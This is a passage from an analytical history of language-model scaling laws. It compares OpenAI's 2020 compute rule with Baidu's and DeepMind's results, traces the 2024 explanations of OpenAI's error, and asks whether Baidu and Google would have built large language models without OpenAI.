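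Others were working on similar questions. In 2019 Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT used a variety of datasets to fit a formula for how error depends on model size and the amount of data together. Kaplan and colleagues described this work as similar to their own and noted that it appeared after they had completed theirs. They also saw parallels with a 2019 paper by Komatsuzaki on how to allocate compute. OpenAI's more distinctive contribution was to forecast the loss achievable with a given amount of compute and work out how to divide that compute between a larger model and more text.

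The rule for dividing it comes from a formula for a model of N parameters after S updates:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained for as long as was useful, and the second is the penalty for stopping early. At a given batch size, compute is proportional to N × S, so doubling the model's size halves the number of updates possible with the same compute. The penalty shrinks quickly as training continues, after which a larger model is a better use of compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that training should stop when the loss is still about 10% above its final level. Researchers usually continued until it was perhaps 2% above. Compared with that, stopping at 10% takes 2.7 times as many parameters to reach the same loss, but 65% less compute.

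For growing budgets, this gives

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

so ten times the compute should buy a model 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times as much text.

Kaplan and colleagues found a problem with their own rule. They estimated that to avoid overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of its training text and predicts new text worse, data should grow as N^0.74, or about five times the text for a model eight times larger. The compute rule adds text more slowly than that. If both laws continued to hold, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

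In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues thought that point was many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. As *The scaling inconsistency* recounts, OpenAI offered an explanation for the conflict in a later paper that extended the laws to images and mathematics problems. But when OpenAI chose GPT-3's size, it was applying its rule close to where its researchers expected the rule to fail.

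### More text or larger models?

In Baidu's word models, the best model size grew in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.69. On Baidu's figures, a laboratory with ten times as much text should build a model 10^0.69, or 4.9, times larger. OpenAI's compute rule matches the same increase in text with a model about 500 times larger.

By Baidu's exponent, a laboratory that wanted a model ten times larger would need 28 times as much text to make good use of it. OpenAI's overfitting estimate gives 5.5 times as much, and its compute rule only 2.3 times.

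Baidu's results therefore suggested collecting more data and enlarging the model more slowly. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy", though they also stressed the importance of more computing power and hoped for methods that would make the curve steeper. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." Their results suggested that a laboratory with a good collection of web text already had most of the data it needed and should spend its next budget on a bigger network.

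Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out the disagreement with Baidu, without explaining it. Part of the reason is that the two groups asked different questions. Hestness and colleagues looked for the best network for a fixed amount of data, and removed most of the usual safeguards against overfitting, so an oversized network would do badly on a small subset of the data. Kaplan and colleagues kept such safeguards when they limited the data. For their compute rule, they assumed there was plenty of text and asked how best to use a fixed amount of compute. Baidu's exponent can be converted into a compute rule if compute is assumed to be proportional to model size times data. With ten times the compute, the rule would call for a model 2.6 times larger and 3.9 times as much text. Baidu never proposed this rule, and a network that passes over its data many times would not follow it exactly, but it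 shows how far apart the two results were.

### DeepMind's correction

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind again measured how best to divide compute between model size and training text. According to *Chinchilla scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, the DeepMind team trained more than 400 language models and found that the two should grow at equal rates. The team tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used about the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher and outperformed it, though Gopher had four times as many parameters.

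| Rule | Model size for ten times the compute | Text for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, converted | × 2.6 | × 3.9 |
| DeepMind, 2022 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | × 5.4 | × 1.9 |

DeepMind also made a mistake. It estimated the rule in three ways, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that one of the fits was faulty. Their corrected fit agrees with the other two, which strengthens the conclusion.

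Two papers from 2024 explain most of the error in OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute it mainly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the numbers that represent each item in the vocabulary and each position in the text, because the trends looked cleaner without them.

Leaving out the embeddings makes little difference in a large model, but in a small one they can contain more parameters than everything else combined. With OpenAI's vocabulary, a transformer with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 6.6 million parameters in its embeddings and 0.4 million elsewhere. One with GPT-2's 48 layers and width of 1,600 has about 82 million in its embeddings and 1,475 million elsewhere. The second model is 3,750 times as large as the first on OpenAI's count, but 224 times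 as large on the full count. OpenAI also left the embeddings out of its compute count, so the effect on the exponent can't be read directly from these ratios, but they show how much its parameter count understates the size of the small models that made up much of the evidence.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), reran the comparison and changed one thing at a time. By the account in *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), they found three main causes:

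- OpenAI left the network's output layer out of its count of compute.
- It raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models.
- It did not adjust the training settings to each model's size.

In OpenAI's original paper, the learning rate took 3,000 updates to reach its full value, or 1.6 billion tokens at the usual batch size. By DeepMind's rule, a model with 10 million parameters should finish training after 200 million tokens, long before the learning rate reaches that value. The slow start therefore made small models need more training than they should have. This made even smaller models look best at small amounts of compute, which exaggerated how fast the best model size grows with compute.

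*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* argues that any team running OpenAI's study under the conditions of 2020 would have got the same biased curve. That is probably too generous to OpenAI. A different group might well have made different mistakes, or fewer, since Hestness and colleagues had already searched for suitable learning rates and batch sizes as their models grew, and had warned that small training sets often need smaller batches.

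### The dispute of July 2026

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 brought the error to a much wider public with its article *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* (roughly, "OpenAI disgraced: the original scaling law had a bug, and a trillion in computing went up in smoke"). The article's main source is "Scaling Laws, Honestly", a blog post by Diogo Almeida, who worked on language-model optimisation at OpenAI when the laws came out.

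Almeida's claim is narrower than the headline. As 新智元 quotes the post, Almeida says that the original law was wrong because of a bug, and that the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind was not just a difference in method. The accusation that OpenAI tricked the rest of the industry comes from the article. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, Almeida admits missing the problem too and asks for a corrective note on the original paper. Shortly before the post, *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) reviewed attempts to reconcile the two results.

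The alleged bug is that OpenAI trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, about 130 billion, and lowered the learning rate to zero over each run. Kaplan and colleagues' description of their standard runs supports both points. Each run made 250,000 updates, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, for a total of 131 billion tokens.

This design could distort the compute rule because the team estimated the result of a smaller budget from the loss partway through a long run. The learning rate was still high at that point, so a run planned to end there would have reached a lower loss. The distortion is worst for short runs. At small budgets it makes large models that train briefly look worse than they are, and at bigger budgets it matters less, so the best model size appears to grow too fast. Kaplan and colleagues reported that other learning-rate schedules made little difference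 at convergence, the end of a long run, but the problem would arise well before then.

DeepMind's researchers had pointed to the same features in 2022. However, *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that Porian and colleagues recovered DeepMind's rule even with a constant learning rate, which is evidence against the learning-rate schedule being the main cause. Almeida seems to have identified a real flaw in the experiment, but probably not the one that caused most of the error. The post adds little to what the 2024 papers had established, except a former insider's view that OpenAI should correct the record.

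### How much of GPT-3's size came from the error?

Porian and colleagues describe OpenAI's rule as influential in setting the size of GPT-3, and the numbers fit, though loosely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* restates the rule for compute in FLOP:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

At GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives about 510 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues defined compute for very small batches, and training at a practical batch size takes about twice as much. Allowing for that brings the answer down to about 310 billion. DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a much smaller model:

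6 × N × 20N = 3.14 × 10²³, so N ≈ 51 billion

with about a trillion tokens of text.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was about 3.4 times the best size by DeepMind's standard, but only a third to a little over half the size that OpenAI's own formula implies. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size would need at most 20% more compute. The formula was therefore a reason to build a very large model, but it left OpenAI some choice about the exact size.

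The mistaken fit probably caused most of the excess in parameters. It doesn't explain the amount of compute, because the error concerned how to divide a budget, not whether a bigger budget would help. The correct division reaches a lower loss for the same compute, so a correct rule would have strengthened the case for spending the money. That rule would still have recommended a model three times the size of Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

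The error did make the project look easier. A trillion tokens is more than three times what GPT-3 trained on, and OpenAI had already thrown away most of its web archive to get acceptable text. If its researchers had known how much text they needed, they might have taken longer to prepare it, filtered it less strictly or settled for a smaller run.

The laws also came too late to have caused OpenAI's belief in scale. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports that Sutskever and Amodei have credited the discovery of these laws with leading them to build ever larger systems. But Amodei's memo on compute dates from 2018 at the latest, well before the paper. OpenAI could still have used the laws to turn a general belief into a specific spending plan, with a forecast of the loss it could expect for a given budget.

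A rival laboratory that had correctly measured the trade-off between model size and training data could have spent GPT-3's compute on a model of about 50 billion parameters and predicted text better than GPT-3 did. That model would have looked less extreme in 2020, when people compared language models mainly by their parameter counts, but the laboratory would have had to be willing to spend just as much money.

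## Was Baidu's finding independent, and why did Baidu not act on it?

Baidu's researchers published their power laws six months before OpenAI announced GPT-1, which suggests that others would have found them without OpenAI. But Dario Amodei, who guided OpenAI's scaling-law research, had worked in the same Baidu laboratory. If both findings came from one group, they are weaker evidence that the discovery was bound to happen.

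### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made separately. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, for example, and Bell and Gray both invented a telephone. Sociologists call such cases multiples. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, explained that people usually infer from multiples that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem. They reason that if one discoverer had failed, another would still have succeeded, because another did.

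In an earlier paper (1961), Merton went further, proposing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that only one person seems to have made. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he still gave individual genius a role. A genius does the work of many less gifted scientists and so makes a discovery happen sooner, but isn't indispensable. If OpenAI played that part, the scaling push would still have happened without it, but later.

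Merton also limited the claim. Historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. Merton warned that if only a few people have funding to work on a problem, the discovery may become anything but inevitable, at least for a time. This applies to very large language models, since few organisations could pay for one.

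Nor does a list of multiples show how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collected estimates from several fields. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results confidentially before publication, more than one team had been working on 2.9% of proteins. Suppose the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is 2% to 3% a year. The chance that nobody does so within 20 years is then

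0.98²⁰ to 0.97²⁰, or about 67% to 54%

Important ideas probably do better, because more people are looking for them. But Clancy also cites the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who was stuck on a problem for 20 years and learned around the end of the Cold War that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

The inference from multiples also requires that the discoverers did not get the idea from the same source. Suppose two laboratories each have a 50% chance of finding something by a certain date. If their chances are independent, there is a 25% chance that neither finds it. If both depend entirely on the same earlier experiment, the chance is 50%, the same as with one laboratory.

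As the newsletter *Measure for Measure* points out, even researchers who work apart rely on what their field already knows. This does little to weaken the inference when the shared knowledge is standard textbook material, but it does more when that knowledge came from one group of colleagues, because without that group perhaps neither discovery would have been made.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for signs of such dependence. If many scientists each have a small, separate chance of making a discovery, the number who make it should follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of one discoverer per idea, five or more people would make the same discovery less than once in 250 cases. They took 12,564 influential papers and grouped those that had displaced the same earlier paper. Large groups were much more common than they would be under a Poisson distribution,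 both in these papers and in three other collections of multiples, including Merton's. They concluded that multiples are not independent events, though they still think breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

The second conclusion needs more support. Large groups could also arise because some ideas are much easier to find than others, and papers that displace the same predecessor share a source almost by definition. Li and colleagues count the double helix as discovered independently by Franklin and Gosling and by Watson and Crick, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's measurements.

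### The speech laboratory

Baidu's scaling research began with speech. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), the company gave a $100 million AI budget to Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded Google Brain. Ng's group in Silicon Valley hired Amodei in November 2014. His background was in biology, and the team wasn't sure what to do with his application until Greg Diamos, an early member, read some of his code.

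Amodei told Fridman that people in the field kept saying they lacked the right algorithms. As a newcomer, he tried giving the speech networks more layers and more data, and they kept getting better. He did not measure this precisely, and he thought it might be a quirk of speech recognition. The Baidu group then published a paper on its speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, with Amodei as first author. Hestness and colleagues cite that paper for its power-law gains from more data, and their speech experiments used the Deep Speech 2 network and its 11,940 hours of recordings.

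Diamos, a co-author of the 2017 paper, described the link between the two projects in a podcast interview, Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024). While the group was improving Baidu's voice search, a colleague named Jesse Engel ran the system with many different settings. One of his plots showed accuracy following a simple formula as the model and the data grew. Diamos later took charge of about 40 researchers and had them spend roughly a year trying to reproduce the effect, and they could not make it fail. He misremembered the paper as coming out in 2016, so his other dates may be unreliable too.

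The two research programmes therefore share an origin. Amodei had seen the speech results, and by 2020 his team at OpenAI had also read the Baidu paper, since Kaplan and colleagues compared their results with it. In his 2024 letter to readers, *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Ng calls the Baidu result a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws.

Amodei took only a general impression with him when he left Baidu. According to Big Technology, he went to Google Brain, stayed ten months and joined OpenAI in 2016, well before the 2017 paper. The impression did not amount to a plan for language. In *Improving AI* (2023), an interview with the investor Anjney Midha, he said that GPT-2 gave him confidence, though he gave earlier dates in other interviews. Kaplan and colleagues still had to work out the scaling law for compute, the part that mattered most for planning GPT-3.

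Ng traces the idea back further, to a chart that two members of his Stanford group had made by 2010, showing that a range of models improved as they grew. The chart persuaded him to start Google Brain with scaling up deep learning as its main goal. In about 2008 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, had advised him to work on algorithms instead. Sutskever was once a postdoctoral researcher under Ng. Baidu, Google Brain and OpenAI were connected from the beginning, so treating them as three independent sources of evidence for the value of scale would count some of that evidence more than once.

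In 2001, thirteen years before Amodei joined Baidu, two Microsoft researchers outside this circle, Banko and Brill, published results that resembled a power law. They used much simpler programs, but their work suggests that anyone with enough data could have found the regularity.

### Where the authors went

Author lists show where some of Baidu's researchers went next.

| Researcher | Paper at Baidu | Later papers on large models |
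|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Deep Speech 2 | GPT-2, the 2020 scaling laws and GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Rewon Child | A speech recognition paper of 2017 | GPT-2, the 2020 scaling laws and GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Heewoo Jun | The 2017 scaling paper | Scaling laws for images, video and mathematics, October 2020 (OpenAI) |
| Sharan Narang, Yanqi Zhou | The 2017 scaling paper | T5 (Google) |
| Mostofa Patwary | The 2017 scaling paper | Megatron-LM (Nvidia) |
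| Jared Casper, Bryan Catanzaro, Patrick LeGresley | Deep Speech 2 | Megatron-LM (Nvidia) |

Jun is not among the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, so the 2017 paper is linked to GPT-3 through Amodei and through people who read it, not through a shared author. The links to Google and Nvidia are closer. Google's T5 paper had nine authors, including Narang and Zhou, and at least four of the six authors on Nvidia's Megatron-LM paper had worked at Baidu.

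A single laboratory may have spread the belief in larger models to the rest of the field. In that case the large models of 2019 and 2020 partly share an origin, and the fact that several companies built them is weaker evidence that they were inevitable than it seems. Alternatively, the belief may already have been so common that these people would have met it anywhere, and the companies may have hired them because they were good at running big experiments. An author list can't settle this, because it doesn't record who argued for what.

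The theory that Baidu seeded the later work is more convincing for the power laws than for the general belief in scale. Among the groups that fitted power laws to neural networks, OpenAI's was led by a former Baidu employee, and Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT knew Baidu's paper. The general belief was older and had more sources, including Ng's Stanford group and Sutskever's experience with image recognition.

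The shared origin weakens the claim that somebody was bound to discover scaling laws, because everything might have looked different without Ng's laboratory. But it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's importance than it first appears, because the source was Baidu. The Baidu team did not cite OpenAI's paper on the sentiment neuron, and nothing in their method depended on it. If nobody had founded OpenAI, the 2017 paper would probably have appeared anyway, Narang and Zhou could still have gone to Google, and Amodei might have stayed there. MWC Barcelona's speaker biography, *Greg Diamos*, credits Diamos with discovering scaling laws two years before OpenAI. This overstates his role, since he was one of nine authors and Joel Hestness was the first author, but Baidu's work did come before OpenAI's.

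### What Baidu's researchers recommended

Hestness and his co-authors did want their readers to scale up. They wrote that larger datasets and models would predictably improve accuracy, and they called this a lower-risk complement to searching for better network designs. Most of their advice, though, was about running an ordinary research programme more efficiently. Hestness and colleagues suggested four main uses for the curves:

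- If a model's error strays from the curve, look for a fault in the training.
- Compare new designs on small datasets, then scale up only the best.
- Estimate what more data or computing would buy before paying for it.
- Tell chip designers how much accuracy a faster processor would add.

None of these requires an enormous language model. Baidu's researchers also hoped for steeper curves, perhaps from filtering the data, which would have helped language models far more than another round of scaling.

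Baidu's researchers saw language models mainly as components of other systems. Their paper introduces them as important parts of speech recognisers and translation systems, which use them to pick the most likely sequence of words. Diamos told Nutanix that language models then served "basically as a spell check". A better language model therefore had limited value for a company that wanted better voice search, whereas ten times as much recorded speech would halve the recogniser's errors.

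The team had also reached the limits of its equipment. Hestness and colleagues noted that spreading their largest models over several GPUs would require significant changes to their software. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, built largely by people who had left Baidu, solved the same problem two years later. But hardware alone can't explain why Baidu did not try something on the scale of GPT-1. According to MWC Barcelona, Diamos helped create the software for a 1,000-GPU training cluster at Baidu. The 50 GPU-years of computation behind the scaling paper would have taken such a cluster only 18 days.

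### How people received the paper

Baidu's paper, by Hestness and colleagues, was noticed outside the company. In March 2018 Adrian Colyer, who wrote a popular blog explaining computer science papers, called the study "really wonderful" and thought it could affect company strategies.

Colyer's strategy was to find a promising model cheaply on a small dataset and then scale it up, much as a start-up looks for a product people want before it expands. He also recommended using the curves to judge whether more data would be worth its cost. He first wrote that more data puts a company on an exponential path of improvement, but corrected this after a reader objected that a power law gives smaller and smaller gains. Evidently, an admirer of the paper could read it as a guide to business investment without seeing it as a reason to train a giant language model.

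Baidu presented its work similarly. In September 2018, three months after GPT-1, Hestness spoke at an AI conference in San Francisco while still at the laboratory. The talk's announcement, Hestness (2018), *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, says the laboratory wanted more data and computing to make its speech and language models accurate enough for products. It also reports that larger models need fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues later relied on this property when they advised training very large models and stopping early. Baidu's researchers had therefore seen another part of OpenAI's argument by 2018, but the announcement presents it as a way to predict training time.

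### Why Baidu did not build one

The most dramatic explanation is that the laboratory fell apart. Big Technology reports that the laboratory's success led to turf battles over technology and resources, and that interference from powerful people in China caused an exodus. Ng declined to comment. The article puts the collapse at about the time of the 2015 dinner that led to OpenAI, but the laboratory published its scaling paper in December 2017 and was presenting new work nine months later, so the collapse can't be a complete explanation.

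Ng announced in March 2017 that he was leaving Baidu, nine months before the scaling paper appeared. The laboratory lost its best-known advocate of scale before it had the results to support his case. Any claim that Ng would have pushed for a giant language model had he stayed is a guess. In these recollections, neither Ng nor Diamos mentions anyone at Baidu proposing such a model or rejecting one.

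Baidu kept working on language models. In 2019 another of its teams released ERNIE, a gap-filling model much like Google's BERT and about the size of BERT's smaller version. To improve on BERT, the team hid whole names and phrases for the model to fill in, instead of single characters. In December 2021, nineteen months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, Baidu announced a larger model than GPT-3, with 260 billion parameters. By then the company could afford such a model and wanted one, which makes it less likely that a lack of money alone had held it back.

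The lack of a reason to build a giant language model explains Baidu's inaction better than the staff departures do. In December 2017, the researchers had the scaling curves and a large team was still in place, but they did not propose such a model. The departures mattered more after GPT-1 and GPT-2 had shown what such a model might be good for, because many of the people best placed to connect those results with the curves were by then working elsewhere.

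A company can use a scaling law to estimate the cost of reducing a model's error, but not the value of doing so. Baidu's measurements made it very likely that a larger model would predict text better, and they helped to estimate C in the earlier condition for a worthwhile bet, p × V > C. They did not measure V, the value of better prediction. Baidu's researchers measured how well their models predicted words, while at OpenAI Radford and colleagues also tested whether a model that predicted words could classify reviews, answer questions and translate. Those tests gave OpenAI a reason to think V might be very large.

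Acting on the finding also required someone able to spend the money. Big Technology reports that OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of the company's computing for GPT-3. Baidu had also given Hestness and his co-authors generous computing, but for a study of many small models that would help its existing products. By October 2019 two of those co-authors, Narang and Zhou, were at Google, where they could ask for much more computing.

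## How far had Google got, and how much of it was independent of OpenAI?

Baidu had the scaling curves but no plan for a very large language model. Google had more of what such a project needed, including its own AI chips and several teams working on text. To judge what Google would have done without OpenAI, we can split its record at June 2018, when OpenAI announced GPT-1. The GPT series did not influence Google's language models from before that date, but some of the later ones may have been a reaction to it.

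### What Google had before GPT-1

Between 2015 and early 2018, Google researchers published almost every part of GPT-1's method.

In the lecture *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, BERT's lead author, Devlin, traces the two-stage training back to a 2015 paper by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google. They trained a small recurrent network to predict text, then fine-tuned it on a classification task, such as recognising that "very funny movie" is praise. GPT-1 used the same two stages with a better network and more text.

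In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and four Google colleagues tried making recurrent language models much larger. Their best single network had about a billion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-1, though most of these described its vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words. They tested it on a standard collection of news sentences, the One Billion Word Benchmark, and reported its loss L as a perplexity:

perplexity = e^L

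At Google, Jozefowicz and colleagues lowered the best perplexity for a single model from 51.3 to 30.0. A perplexity of 30 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. By April 2017 Jozefowicz had moved to OpenAI and co-written the sentiment neuron paper, so OpenAI's first step towards GPT-1 drew on experience from Google.

In January 2017, more than three years before GPT-3, Noam Shazeer and others at Google published a sparse language model. Each sparse layer contained thousands of small "expert" networks, and a gating network chose a few of them for each word. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, more than three-quarters of GPT-3's count, but used only a tiny fraction of them at a time. A smaller version reached a perplexity of 28.0 on the news benchmark.

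The transformer followed in June 2017. Its encoder read the original sentence, and every position in it could draw on every other. Its decoder then wrote the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's output and the tokens it had already written. In early 2018 Peter Liu and colleagues at Google dropped the encoder. They wanted a model that could write Wikipedia articles from their sources, which can be very long. They joined the sources and the article into a single sequence of up to 11,000 tokens and trained the decoder to predict it from left to right.

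This is the decoder-only design. In simplified form, a transformer layer replaces the contents x of each position with a weighted average over positions:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

In an encoder any of the weights can be above zero, but in a decoder-only model wᵢⱼ = 0 whenever j > i, so no position can use information from later in the text. The model can therefore be trained on every position of a passage at once, predicting each next token without access to it. The design also removes the distinction between input and output, since a user can start the text with a document, a question or worked examples, and the model continues it. OpenAI used this design for GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

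Google researchers had also begun using language models on tasks without fine-tuning. In June 2018, the month of GPT-1, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le published a method for working out who "they" are in sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used language models to calculate which version was more probable. This gave the right answer about 64% of the time, without any training on the task. GPT-1's test with the added word "very" used the same idea, and the two papers appeared too close together for either to have copied the other.

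So GPT-1 was the first to combine these parts, and Google was close behind. In August 2018, Rami Al-Rfou and others at Google published a 64-layer transformer that predicted text one character at a time. It had 235 million parameters, about twice as many as GPT-1, and Devlin and colleagues called it the largest transformer they had found in the literature. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-1, Al-Rfou's team did not pretrain the model for use on other tasks.

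Shazeer co-wrote four of the five main papers from this period, all except Dai and Le's, and was an author on three of the five later projects discussed below. Google's early lead therefore depended on fewer people than you might guess from the number of papers. But Shazeer's interest in very large models predated GPT-1 and did not depend on OpenAI.

### What Google's later models were for

Google's closest large model to GPT from late 2018 to mid-2020 came from a project on programming tools. Researchers usually spread training over many processors by giving each one a full copy of the model and a different share of the examples, so the model has to fit in a single processor's memory. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) presented a language for splitting up the model itself, for example by storing part of each large table of numbers on each processor.

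To demonstrate it, they trained seven decoder-only language models with 140 million to 4.9 billion parameters. The largest had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-2, which OpenAI announced three months later. It trained for 13 hours on 512 TPU cores. At the roughly 6 petaflop/s that the team reported for its largest models, that comes to

13 hours × 6 petaflop/s ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about half of what BERT-Large took. Its perplexity on the news benchmark was 23.5, the best published result.

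Shazeer and colleagues printed sample sentences from these models, all beginning "According to Ray Kurzweil". The smallest model described Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, as a "professor of musical economics". The researchers noted that all the models wrote mostly grammatical sentences, but that the larger models' sentences reflected more knowledge of the world. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, they did not test the models on other tasks. They were demonstrating a tool, and reported only perplexity for these models and translation scores for separate ones.

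The results on scale were also mixed. Doubling the model from 2.5 to 4.9 billion parameters improved perplexity on the news sentences only from 24.1 to 24.0, though a small adjustment then brought it to 23.5. On a larger collection of Wikipedia text, the same doubling improved perplexity from 6.24 to 6.01. The news collection was probably too small for such a large model.

Google built BERT to classify text and find answers rather than to write. In the lecture, Devlin says one reason earlier language models read in one direction is that doing so gives a proper probability for a whole text, which a model needs in order to write, and he comments, "We don't care about this."

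Devlin and colleagues had evidence for training BERT to fill gaps in text. They trained a left-to-right model like GPT-1 on their own, larger collection of text and compared it with a gap-filling model of the same size. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages, the left-to-right model scored 77.8 and the gap-filling model 87.9. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the scores were 77.5 and 86.5. GPT-1's approach therefore looked like the wrong one to scale up for anyone who planned to fine-tune.

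T5, from October 2019, could write as well as classify. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) treated every task as producing text from text. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", the model should answer "Das ist gut." The team kept both halves of the original transformer, pretrained T5 to restore short runs of words removed from text, and then fine-tuned it on each task or group of tasks. GPT-2 could also respond to an instruction of sorts. Adding "TL;DR:" after an article prompted a summary, though OpenAI had never trained it to summarise. Raffel and colleagues described testing a model on tasks it hadn't been trained for, but wrote that they would focus on fine-tuning instead.

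The other two projects were more specialised. The chatbot Meena was trained on public social media conversations, and GShard translated 100 languages into English using sparse layers derived from the 2017 design. BERT, T5, Meena and GShard were all large for their time and purpose, but none was a general left-to-right model that users could direct with examples.

### What Google's researchers knew about scale

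BERT's developers trained it in six sizes. Accuracy on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 77.9% with the smallest to 86.6% with the largest. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, which has only 3,600 labelled examples, it rose from 79.8% to 87.8%. Researchers already knew that larger models helped when there was plenty of labelled data. Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models also help on small tasks. In the lecture, Devlin added that the gains had not levelled off.

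Researchers outside Google could see the trend too. Sam Bowman, who checked entries to a public ranking of language systems while at New York University, told Quanta Magazine (2025) he had noticed that more and more of the progress came from "old or simple ideas scaled up". The usual assumption at the time was that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Much of the evidence for scale in 2019 came from BERT and its successors, not the GPT series.

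The T5 team studied how best to use four times as much compute, starting from a model of 220 million parameters. The scores below are averages on SuperGLUE.

| Use of four times the compute | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 71.4 |
| Train four times as long | 74.7 |
| Double the model and train twice as long | 77.2 |
| Make the model four times larger | 78.0 |
| Combine four separately trained models | 71.7 |

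Raffel and colleagues then trained models of up to 11 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. The largest scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE and set records on 18 of 24 tests. The researchers considered its size the most important ingredient in these results. GPT-3 later scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE from examples in the prompt, though its training used about eight times as much compute. By benchmark scores, the measure most researchers used, Google was ahead of OpenAI before and after GPT-3.

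The T5 team also had plenty of text. It cleaned a public web archive down to about 750 gigabytes and released the result. That was more than the 570 gigabytes OpenAI kept from the same archive for GPT-3.

In support of scaling, the T5 paper cites Jozefowicz's 2016 paper, Shazeer's 2017 sparse model, Baidu's scaling study and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". It also cites several recent results from pretrained models, including GPT-2. Google's researchers would have had most of these reasons without OpenAI.

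### OpenAI's influence on the later work

A reference to an OpenAI model shows only that Google's researchers knew of it. Each project's start date would be better evidence, but the papers on BERT, T5 and Meena do not give one. The judgements in the table therefore rest on what the developers wrote, when they trained their models and what earlier work they built on.

| Project | Evidence | Judgement |
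|---|---|---|
| BERT, October 2018 | Its developers matched one version to GPT-1's size and presented the design as a correction of GPT-1 | Prompted by OpenAI, at least in its published form |
| Mesh-TensorFlow, November 2018 | None of the paper's 26 references is to an OpenAI paper, and the models continue Google's work of 2016 and 2017 | Independent |
| T5, October 2019 | Its developers named GPT-2 as one of three inspirations for the common text format | Unclear, but probably not dependent on OpenAI |
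| Meena, January 2020 | Its developers compared its size and training data with GPT-2's, but Google's work on similar chatbots began in 2015 | Independent in aim, unclear in size |
| GShard, June 2020 | Google trained it in April 2020, before the GPT-3 paper, and based it on the 2017 sparse design | Probably independent |

BERT is the clearest case of OpenAI's influence on Google. The BERT paper describes the smaller BERT model and GPT-1 as nearly identical apart from which words each position can use. Google Research's announcement, *Open Sourcing BERT*, also compares the two designs, along with an earlier model called ELMo. BERT came out four months after GPT-1 and took four days to train, so the team had time to start after reading OpenAI's paper. But the team may just as well have started earlier and adopted GPT-1 as a comparison partway through.

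Work other than GPT-1 could have prompted Google to build BERT. By early 2018, ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and a fine-tuning method by Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder had both shown that pretraining helps on many tasks. Both used recurrent networks, and replacing those with a transformer was an obvious step for Google, which had invented the transformer. Without GPT-1, something like BERT would probably have appeared within months, though perhaps at a different size and compared against a different model.

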